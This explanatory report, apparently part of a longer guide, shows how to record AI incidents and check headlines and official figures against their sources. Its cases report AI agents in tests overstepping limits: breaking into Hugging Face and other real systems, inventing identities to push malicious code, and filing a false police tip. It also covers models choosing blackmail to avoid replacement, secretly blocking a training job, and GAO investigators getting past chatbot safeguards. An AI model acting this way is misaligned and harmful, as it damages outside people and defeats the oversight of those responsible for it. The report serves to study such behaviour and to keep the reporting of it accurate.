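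The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

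The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Their task was to exploit an assigned piece of software and recover a hidden answer, and OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet. The test set contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly. Agents that were stuck on such tasks looked for the solutions elsewhere. In reasoning that OpenAI has published, one agent called the attack on an outside company "arguably unauthorized" but went along with it, while others refused to take part.

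One model's release status needed a correction. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Two days later TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) described one of the two models as "not yet released to the public", which suggests that a release was planned. On 28 July OpenAI clarified that the model was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release. According to the August account, the prototype drove most of the attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

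"Deployed AI attacked Hugging Face" is therefore wrong about both the main model and the set-up in which Sol was running. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromises infrastructure during the same evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). The figure is OpenAI's own and comes from a reconstruction, but it is still a good reason not to treat the attack as a forecast of what ChatGPT will do for its users.

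Calling the event "only a test" is no better, because Hugging Face's security team had to find the intruder, stop it and repair the damage, as it would after any other break-in. A fair label would be "Demonstrated in a test with reduced safeguards, mainly by an internal-only model; the incident affected Hugging Face and accounts on four other services."

### Anthropic's three incidents, later four

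OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

In four of the six runs, Opus 4.7 hit the same company, where it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems and then entered the infrastructure of a security company that owned one of them. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into one company's application. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not intend this model for general release. By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had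 noticed anything.

According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. This was false, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data. So the models had an instruction to attack and a false description of their surroundings, which makes these cases quite different from a model breaking into a company unprompted.

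The models' beliefs are harder to establish. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to have mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed. It had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise. The research model had stopped once it realised its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns.

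An incident record should therefore state the model's instructions as fact and its beliefs as an interpretation, noting who made it and when. The September revision makes little difference to the AI Incident Database, whose editors ask about cause and harm, but a large one to a catalogue like METR's, which includes a case only if the agent acted deliberately.

In August, Anthropic also found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. That brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe.

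Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Both points are relevant to judging whether a Claude subscription is dangerous, but they don't change what happened to the company whose database Opus 4.7 entered. A record for the original three incidents should therefore cover both the test conditions and the effects on real systems: "Demonstrated in a test, with production safeguards off and an internet connection that the testers didn't know about; incidents that affected three organisations, plus other systems that Mythos 5 reached."

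### The UK institute's 19 actions

In late July the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test, which occurred in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5's 17 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

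The figure of 19 is easy to misuse because it is not a count of separate incidents. AISI explains that most of the 19 belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, and it also sent messages and files to other people. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

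AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some of the actions had a limited effect. Anthropic writes that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be true, because someone can spend time dealing with fake colleagues without losing data or money. Under the AI Incident Database's definitions, this is a clear near harm, because the attack could have succeeded and a person outside the system stopped it. The OECD monitor counts something as an incident only if harm has occurred, so the same events would more likely count as a hazard there.

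The agents' instructions were more detailed than in Anthropic's cases. According to a post of 4 August (OpenAI, 2026), the instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. They did not cover what the agents were allowed to do with their internet access, which AISI had switched on so that they could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. This mistake can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. None of the agents had instructions to deceive anyone.

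AISI writes that the incident "occurred in a controlled evaluation, not in ordinary use". AISI is right that this was not ordinary use, and the point is worth repeating. But "controlled" is doubtful, because the activity began on 25 July and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, through general monitoring not designed for the purpose. A CSET annotator would do better to record operational conditions. The label could read: "Demonstrated in a test, with live internet access and cyber filters off; a near-harm incident that affected open-source maintainers and other GitHub users."

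### The false police tip

The last case involved no hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four categories of unwanted behaviour, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Claude Haiku 4.5 landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

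A full record of the event might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Dates | Event on 18 July 2026, discovery on 28 September, public disclosure on 9 October |
| System and release status | Claude Haiku 4.5, available to the public |
| Stage | Demonstrated in a test |
| Setting | Live websites, chosen at random |
| Task | Make up example tasks for each page and carry them out |
| Safeguards | Written instructions that banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general |
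| Affected | Philadelphia Police Department |
| Consequence | Near harm: police received a false witness statement but did not pass it on for investigation |

Because the dates are recorded separately, readers can see that 72 days passed before Anthropic found the tip in its own logs. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Accounts differ slightly on why the tip did no damage. Bot Mutiny reports that the tip itself was flagged as spam, whereas Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says the tip entered police records and only the notification email went to spam. In both accounts, something outside the AI system kept a false lead from reaching detectives, so the case meets the definition of near harm.

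No customer or other member of the public was using Haiku 4.5 in this incident, and nobody needed its tasks done. This differs from the invented purchasing agent described earlier, whose behaviour counted as "measured in use" because office staff relied on it for real supplies. The label "deployed AI" is still more tempting here than in the hacking cases, because anyone can buy Haiku 4.5. The headline of Sinkewicz (2026), *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, doesn't mention a test, although the summary underneath does.

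Anthropic regards this case and the others in the same report as much less severe than its cybersecurity incidents, and judges that they had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of the damage, but the tip may be more representative of ordinary use. Many customers let an agent browse the web and fill in forms under a short list of prohibitions, roughly as Anthropic did, while customers rarely tell a model to break into a network.

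### What the counts can support

The number of events depends on the unit used to count them. Claude's break-ins during misconfigured tests count as two OECD entries, three or four incidents (depending on whether the source dates from July or September), or six or seven test runs. The UK case counts as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. All of these figures are correct, but a chart that mixed units would be meaningless.

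Some duplicates are impossible to detect from outside. In its post of 4 August, OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test in an environment run by Irregular, because the site had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic's description of the company that Opus 4.7 attacked is very similar, with the same kind of name match and the same testing partner. The two companies may have reported attacks on the same victim, but neither names the victim, so an editor can't tell whether to create one record or two.

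The AI Incident Database allows one record for a whole campaign and another for a single event within it, if each is useful on its own and the evidence supports both. Editors are supposed to link the two records, and anyone computing a total needs to follow the links to avoid counting the event twice.

Missing events are a bigger problem than duplicates. An event can enter a public collection only if somebody publishes something about it, usually a news outlet, a court, a regulator or the company responsible. In the 2026 cases, two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed, and the Philadelphia police didn't know that they had a tip from an AI. If Anthropic had never searched its logs, these events would probably not be in any database.

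Publicity also prompts people to look for more incidents. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it came across the January incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's four break-ins look like a sudden outbreak in the summer of 2026 when sorted by date of disclosure, but the first happened in January. Atherton and McGregor require editors to use the date of the event where they can establish it, and the date of publication only as a last resort. This helps, but it can't correct for earlier years when nobody was looking for incidents.

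If 100 reportable events happened every year and the share made public rose from 10% to 30% (invented numbers), the public count would triple from 10 to 30 with no change in the number of events. Reporting may soon rise in a similar way, because the White House has ordered AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). A jump in the number of incidents recorded in databases in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that AI systems had become more dangerous.

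Incident databases draw on much the same news stories, so they aren't independent. Estimating undetected misuse from the overlap between two of them would therefore give too low a total.

These counts can still show that something has happened at least once, and they give a minimum for how often. They are also a good source of ideas about what to test and where to look, since different laboratories often see similar failures. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because none of the collections has a denominator. They also can't be used to rank developers by safety, because the companies that search hardest and publish most will have the longest lists.

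To use an incident count, readers need to know what it counts, when the search was done and how many cases come from each stage, such as testing or real use. "AI agents have caused dozens of incidents" includes none of this. A report could instead describe METR's total as "44 selected cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, 18 of them from METR's own tests and most of the rest probably from real use".

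## How to check news coverage against its source

Incident databases get much of their material from news stories, so a headline that leaves out the word "test" can become a database entry. A reader can check a story by finding the document behind it, listing the conditions attached to the finding, and seeing which of them appear in the headline, the subheading and the text. The test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair is a good case to practise on, because Anthropic published the design and the many outlets that retold it left out different parts.

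### The test and its 84%

The engineer was a fictional character in a *constructed scenario*, a situation invented to test whether a model will behave badly under particular pressures. In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic explains that testers asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

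When it had more options, the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival ethically, such as by emailing pleas to decision-makers. The testers therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

The 84% is the share of runs that ended in blackmail in one version of this scenario. In that version, the emails described the replacement as more capable but with the same values. The rate was higher when the emails implied different values, but the card doesn't say how much higher. The passage also doesn't give the number of runs.

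The same card describes extreme actions of this kind as "rare and difficult to elicit" across everything Anthropic tried on the final model. This is consistent with the 84% figure, which comes from a scenario designed to produce the behaviour. A reader who sees only one of the two will get the wrong idea.

### The study of 16 models and its 96%

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email at a fictional company. In the main version it also had a goal, to serve American interests, which conflicted with the company's new plans. Opus 4's results, each out of 100 runs, show how much depended on the set-up:

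| Version of the test | Opus 4's blackmail rate |
| --- | --- |
| Conflict over goals and threat of replacement | 96% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Conflict and threat, plus instructions that ruled out using personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Neither conflict nor threat | 0% |

The 84% and 96% figures come from different set-ups, so they don't show that the problem grew between May and June. The 84% figure is most comparable to the 86% figure, because in both cases the replacement model shared the old model's aims.

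Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models, one of them Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. They closed off alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody senior was reachable. The 96% therefore reflects both Opus 4's own tendencies and the researchers' skill at finding a prompt that makes it misbehave.

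Anthropic wrote that it was not aware of any such behaviour in real deployments of its own or other companies' models, so the finding counts as "demonstrated in a test". Anthropic's statement is not a measured rate of zero, because the study doesn't describe a search of real usage that would have caught a case.

### What the headlines kept

Neither BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* nor Fortune's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) mentions a test in its headline, but both articles explain the fictional company and the forced choice. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, reads like a crime report. Ynetnews' headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, replaces the invented engineer with real people, although the subheading begins "In a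 simulation". Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), fairly describes a demonstration, but the article leaves out the forced choice.

A month later the news agency AFP distributed a story about deceptive AI models. Dawn ran it as *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (2025), and Fortune (2025) added "during stress-testing scenarios" to the end of that headline. The article says that Claude "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". In Fortune's layout, the statement that such behaviour appears only in deliberate stress tests comes eight paragraphs later.

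| Account | Test in the headline? | Fictional set-up in the text? | Forced choice in the text? | Rate in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBC | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Nolan | No | Yes | Yes | "In most" scenarios |
| The Decoder | No | Only as a "test" | No | 84% |
| Ynetnews | Only in the subheading | Yes | Yes | "In most cases" |
| Axios | No | Only the emails | No | "On multiple occasions" |
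| Dawn (AFP story) | No | No | No | None |

None of these six articles mentions both the forced choice and the 84% figure. The BBC quoted "rare and difficult to elicit" but left out the percentage, and The Decoder did the reverse, so their readers could have formed opposite impressions of the same system card. The Decoder also opened by linking the blackmail to the model's ASL-3 rating, which was about weapons.

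One of the worst headlines, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025), turned the test into a prediction about the reader. Its subheading does pair Opus 4's 84% blackmail rate with the forced choice "between blackmail and being deactivated". *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) also addressed the reader directly and left "in recent simulations" to the subheading. That headline refers to a scenario from the June study in which a model could cancel an emergency alert for a trapped executive. Anthropic itself called the scenario "extremely contrived".

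Rewriting a news story loses more detail. The Vibes' *AI now lying, scheming and even threatening their creators* (2025), based on the AFP story, reports that Claude "apparently blackmailed an engineer". The hedge is misplaced because nobody doubted that the model had written the threat. The article keeps AFP's sentence about stress tests but never mentions that the engineer was fictional, which readers needed to know.

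These headlines had room to mention that the behaviour occurred in a test, as IBTimes UK did in *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*.

### May 2026: a perfect score

The follow-up led to errors in the other direction. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the evaluation, meaning that none of them ever chose blackmail.

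The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. It describes the zero for Opus 4.5 as a result on current tests, "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". It also discloses that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios similar to the evaluation. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A perfect score from Haiku 4.5 may therefore partly reflect its training on similar scenarios.

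Later models did not train on those scenarios, so their scores are better evidence, although their training text may still have included descriptions of the famous test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on older models, which predate the test's publication and so could not have trained on descriptions of it.

In one experiment, training a model on examples of refusing temptations similar to those in the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. Those conversations look nothing like the test, which is some reason to think the improvement extends beyond it.

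Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* summarised this as "The problem is now considered solved". In Gulf News, Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* made clear that the executive did not exist, but also reported that Anthropic claimed to have "fully removed" the misalignment from newer models. The Jerusalem Post correctly limited the claim, reporting that newer models had ceased engaging in blackmail "during testing" and that Anthropic still treated the issue as an active safety problem.

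Evidence against "solved" appeared within months. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in new fictional scenarios. In one, an AI research agent had to run a training job it had objected to on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the job without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly. Lynch and colleagues state that these cases "are not real-world incidents", and warn against ranking models by the rates because they tailored the scenarios to some models more than others.

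### Is a contrived scenario worth reporting?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes the scholarly case against research of this kind, comparing studies of AI "scheming" with the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s, in which hopeful researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. It finds many claims about scheming anecdotal, suspects motivated reasoning, and notes that the press often repeats the claims with fanfare. It doesn't claim that scheming is impossible. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), about a later Anthropic experiment with a fictional chief executive, also raises the question of the company's incentives.

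The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal applies more to the quoted blackmail emails than to the June study, which had 100 runs per condition and a control. Anthropic concedes a different weakness in the study, which is that the prompts put the affair and the shutdown right next to each other. The model may have used the affair because a story that mentions an affair usually does something with it. The 2026 follow-up by Kutasov and colleagues strengthens this objection. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs in stories behave. In a related test, misbehaviour was more frequent when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

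Anthropic defends the test by saying that it was looking for failures before they occurred in use, and that this requires creating conditions that are still uncommon. The follow-up also supports this defence. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training was chat without tools, although the company was already selling models that use tools. The contrived test had exposed a real gap, and Anthropic changed its training as a result.

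One experiment bears on whether Opus 4 was just playing along with an obvious test. The researchers told it that it was either in an evaluation or in real deployment, and asked it to decide which before acting. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation. If it had been playing along, it should have blackmailed more often when it called the situation an evaluation. However, Anthropic points out that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The figures also imply an overall blackmail rate of between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the runs where the model didn't say which situation it was in. So a few added lines brought the rate far below the headline figures.

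The critics are right that neither the 84% nor the 96% figure can be used to estimate how often a working AI agent will blackmail someone. But one well-documented failure is enough to show that the models' safety training could fail under pressure. The test did show this, and the result was worth publishing.

### A drone simulation that nobody ran

Sometimes a story matches its source and the source is wrong. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's published summary described a "simulated test" in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its human operator when the operator withheld permission to strike. News outlets around the world repeated the account.

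On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", because he considered the outcome plausible anyway. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation.

Asking for a record of the simulation would have caught this mistake, but comparing the headlines with the society's summary would not, because the summary itself used the words "simulated test". A real simulation has a date, a piece of software and somebody who ran it, and the summary included none of these details. The event was therefore at the "claimed" stage on the day of publication, and the correction withdrew the claim that it had happened. Hamilton's view that a drone might behave this way is a separate prediction,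 which the correction did not withdraw.

### Moltbook and the people behind the agents

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026, was meant for AI agents to post on while people watched. People soon spread screenshots of agents founding a religion and discussing how to talk without human oversight. The posts existed, but it was often unclear who had written them or told an agent to write them.

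The security company Wiz, which found the site's database exposed, reported in February that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The site also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as one. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person was intervening. None of the viral episodes that Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is only indirect evidence, because a person can also write instructions for an agent that posts on schedule.

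For most of the famous screenshots, people observed an AI agent's account posting the text in actual use, but only claimed that the agent had decided by itself to post it. That isn't a reason to dismiss everything OpenClaw agents do. Lynch and colleagues cite a case from ordinary use in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, which then published a personal attack on him. The target was a real person, but their descriptions of the agent as autonomous and its aim as coercion are interpretations that need their own evidence.

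### Where the exaggeration enters

Sumner and colleagues (2014) tested whether journalists are to blame for exaggeration in health news in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They then checked each release and story for claims that went beyond the paper.

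| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More direct advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the universities' announcements. But the study was observational, so press officers and journalists may have exaggerated some of the same findings independently.

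Adams and colleagues (2019) followed it with a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*. The researchers took 312 press releases from nine British press offices and randomly assigned some to receive more cautious wording, an explicit caveat about causes, or both. Among releases assigned to cautious wording, 56% of news headlines matched the strength of the evidence, against 52% for the others. The difference is small partly because press offices could reject the changes and some of the other releases were already cautious. When releases are grouped by the wording that went out, the figures are 60% and 32%, but that comparison is no longer fully random. Cautious wording did not reduce coverage, since 55% of releases in each group made the news.

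Neither study was about AI. The closest parallel is applying animal results to people, which resembles applying test results to real use. AI developers also have products to sell, and they announce results through system cards, blog posts and employees' social media accounts. A journalist may quote any one of these alone. A similar trial would be feasible for AI. A developer or testing institute could write two summaries of each result, one with the test condition in the first sentence, randomly choose which to publish, and count how many headlines mention a test.

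In the blackmail coverage, some exaggeration began with the press and some began closer to the source. The system card contained every important condition, but the May 2025 headlines omitted them. The first chart in the June study, however, shows only five models, all with rates of at least 79%. Nolan (2025) accordingly called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest in Fortune's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The full chart further down includes GPT-4o at 15%, Qwen3 at 9% and Llama 4 Maverick at zero. (A small addition to the prompt raised Maverick's rate to 12%.) In its own 2026 summary, Anthropic wrote that models had "blackmailed engineers". It had mentioned "experimental scenarios" one sentence earlier, but that context is easily lost when the claim is repeated. In its full headline, Heise asked why Claude had "blackmailed software developers".

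### Wording rules for evaluators

Evaluators can't choose the headlines, but they can write sentences that are hard to quote misleadingly.

1. Put the test condition in the same sentence as the number. A caveat in the next paragraph will not travel with it.
2. Call invented people fictional every time, as in "threatened a fictional engineer".
3. State what the percentage is a percentage of. "In 84% of runs of one scenario" is clearer than "84% of the time".
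4. Report a test in the past tense. "Chose blackmail" describes a result, whereas "will blackmail" is a forecast.
5. Mention any options that the testers removed, because a choice between two bad actions differs from an unprompted one.
6. Say whether anyone has seen the behaviour in real use, and how they looked.
7. Apply the same rules to good news. "Scored zero on this test" should not become "no longer blackmails".
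8. Treat each chart and social media post as if it were the only thing people will see. If a chart leaves out the lowest results, its title should say so.

These rules cost very little space. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", has 57 characters. This one has 59:

*In a fictional test, AI chose blackmail over being replaced*

A subheading could add the missing details: "Claude Opus 4 threatened a fictional engineer in 84% of runs of a scenario that left it no other way to avoid replacement."

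## How to check policy documents and official reports

Officials take figures from company announcements, academic papers and news stories, and other people then cite the officials. Each repetition makes a figure look better supported without adding evidence. To check a figure, a reviewer should follow the citations back to the first record, use that record to classify the capability as claimed, demonstrated or deployed, and not count repetition by institutions as further evidence.

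A claim can quickly lose its attribution when policymakers repeat it. After Anthropic reported on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst wrote to a federal office to ask how it would respond. In the letter, which Senator Hassan's office published, they wrote, "These autonomous AI cyberattacks were successful against several targeted entities". The next sentence quotes Anthropic, so a careful reader can find the source, but the senators stated as fact what only Anthropic had reported. The word "autonomous" also leaves out the human operators Anthropic had described. Anyone who cites the letter is citing two US senators, but the evidence is still one company's account, so the capability is still at the claimed stage.

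### The 80% ransomware statistic

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT Sloan and two employees of the company Safe Security finished a working paper on ransomware. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". The figure looks like a measurement of real-world use because it has a numerator, a denominator and a time period.

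Their own tables show where both numbers came from:

| Ransomware group | Attacks in 2024 | In the 2,272? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 |

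Siegel and colleagues' numerator is every 2024 attack by eight groups, so a group that had once used a chatbot to polish an email would add all its attacks to the total. The result also depends heavily on which groups are on the list. Without LockBit, the share falls to 52%, and without RansomHub as well, it falls to 32%.

The denominator has a separate fault, which seems to have attracted less attention. The paper presents 2,811 as the number of recorded ransomware incidents in 2023 and 2024. It is exactly the number that these ten groups carried out in 2024 alone, and the same table lists another 2,751 for 2023. So the 80.83% appears to be eight groups' share of ten groups' attacks, with every other ransomware gang left out. (The table's title calls all ten "AI Associated", which would make the share 100%.)

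The evidence for the labels is uneven. For Akira, Siegel and colleagues cite a web page titled as saying the group is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That forecast can't show that Akira used AI in 314 attacks the year before. The source for Funksec is more relevant, a security company's report on ransomware "powered by AI", but Funksec accounts for under 3% of the total. Elsewhere they mix in laboratory work. They present EyeSpy as a recent example of autonomous attacks, but they describe it in a footnote as a proof of concept.

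The paper's wording is also stronger in the executive summary and subtitle than in the body. The body describes attacks by groups "utilizing AI", but the executive summary states that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", and the subtitle calls the attacks "AI-Driven". According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, an MIT Sloan blog post was then titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence".

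By September 2025, the university's reputation was lending the figure credibility. Mugglehead credited it to a "top-ranking school", and Rosenquist (2025) told readers they could download the report from MIT. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from "comprehensive, real-world data". The data covered real attacks but didn't record whether AI had played a part in them.

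Kevin Beaumont, who would also criticise Anthropic's GTG-1002 report a few weeks later, objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without any evidence. He monitors many of them and said the description was untrue. He also pointed out that one supposed example, the malware Emotet, had been gone for years. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, called the paper absurd. (WannaCry is one of its examples of an "AI-powered" attack.)

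MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine reports that the school kept the blog post but gave it a more neutral title, about AI's broader role in cyberattacks. The September retellings stayed online because a withdrawal changes only the original page. Before repeating a striking figure, it therefore helps to search for the source's title with the word "withdrawn".

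Beaumont overstated the opposite case. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his argument that incident responders keep finding familiar ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". But how an intruder got in doesn't show whether AI wrote the malware. By then, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to develop and distribute ransomware. This was only one company's account, but it was a reason not to put the share at zero. The evidence in 2025 supported saying that some criminals reportedly used AI, but nobody knew in what share of attacks.

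### The GAO's covert chatbot test

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, released the results of a secret test of four chatbots. GAO's report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), is the first record of the test. It says that investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help with an attack. They gave two platforms a scenario about a bomb and the other two a scenario about the electricity grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO assigned the scenarios at random and tested each platform once.

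Each of the four platforms produced, in less than 12 hours, information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and execute an attack. All four also refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past these measures with widely known techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. It did not reveal which platform produced which plan.

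The stage is "demonstrated in a test". This is stronger evidence about public products than many laboratory results because the investigators tested the publicly available versions, with the safeguards on and without the companies' knowledge. In the AISI's Zero Energy test, by contrast, the cyber safeguards were off.

GAO tested each platform only once, which limits what we can conclude. If the four platforms were equally easy to get past, we could infer from four successes in four runs that people as persistent as GAO's investigators succeed at least about 47% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). For any one platform, the success rate could be as low as 5%. The test therefore can't rank the platforms, especially since they faced different scenarios. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).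 All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring.

GAO's investigators tested the plans but didn't carry any of them out, so the test can't show whether a real attacker would obtain the materials, follow the instructions correctly or escape notice. It also can't show how many would-be attackers turn to a chatbot, or how many give up when a company suspends their account. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new. It says the platforms assembled it in hours "rather than weeks or months", but describes no comparison group that did the same task without a chatbot. Anthropic's trial of written biological plans, which produced the 25% and 63% figures, did have one.

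### Did the safeguards fail?

GAO's summary page describes the result in two ways. According to the "Highlights" section, the platforms produced "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", while according to the "Fast Facts" at the top, they produced "verified, feasible attacks". The first description is more accurate because no attack took place, but hurried readers will see the second.

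Journalists emphasized different parts of the story. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) has a subheading saying that guardrails "failed to prevent" the plans. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) has a headline about a general capability and mentions the bypassed safeguards in the description underneath.

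| Account | How it describes the result | What a reader may infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAO, Highlights | Prompts triggered the safeguards and investigators circumvented them | A test in which the safeguards resisted |
| GAO, Fast Facts | "Verified, feasible attacks" | More than written plans |
| Kevin Walsh of GAO, in an interview | "Those safeguards didn't work" | Little or no resistance |
| Dille | Guardrails "failed to prevent" the plans | The safeguards didn't stop the investigators |
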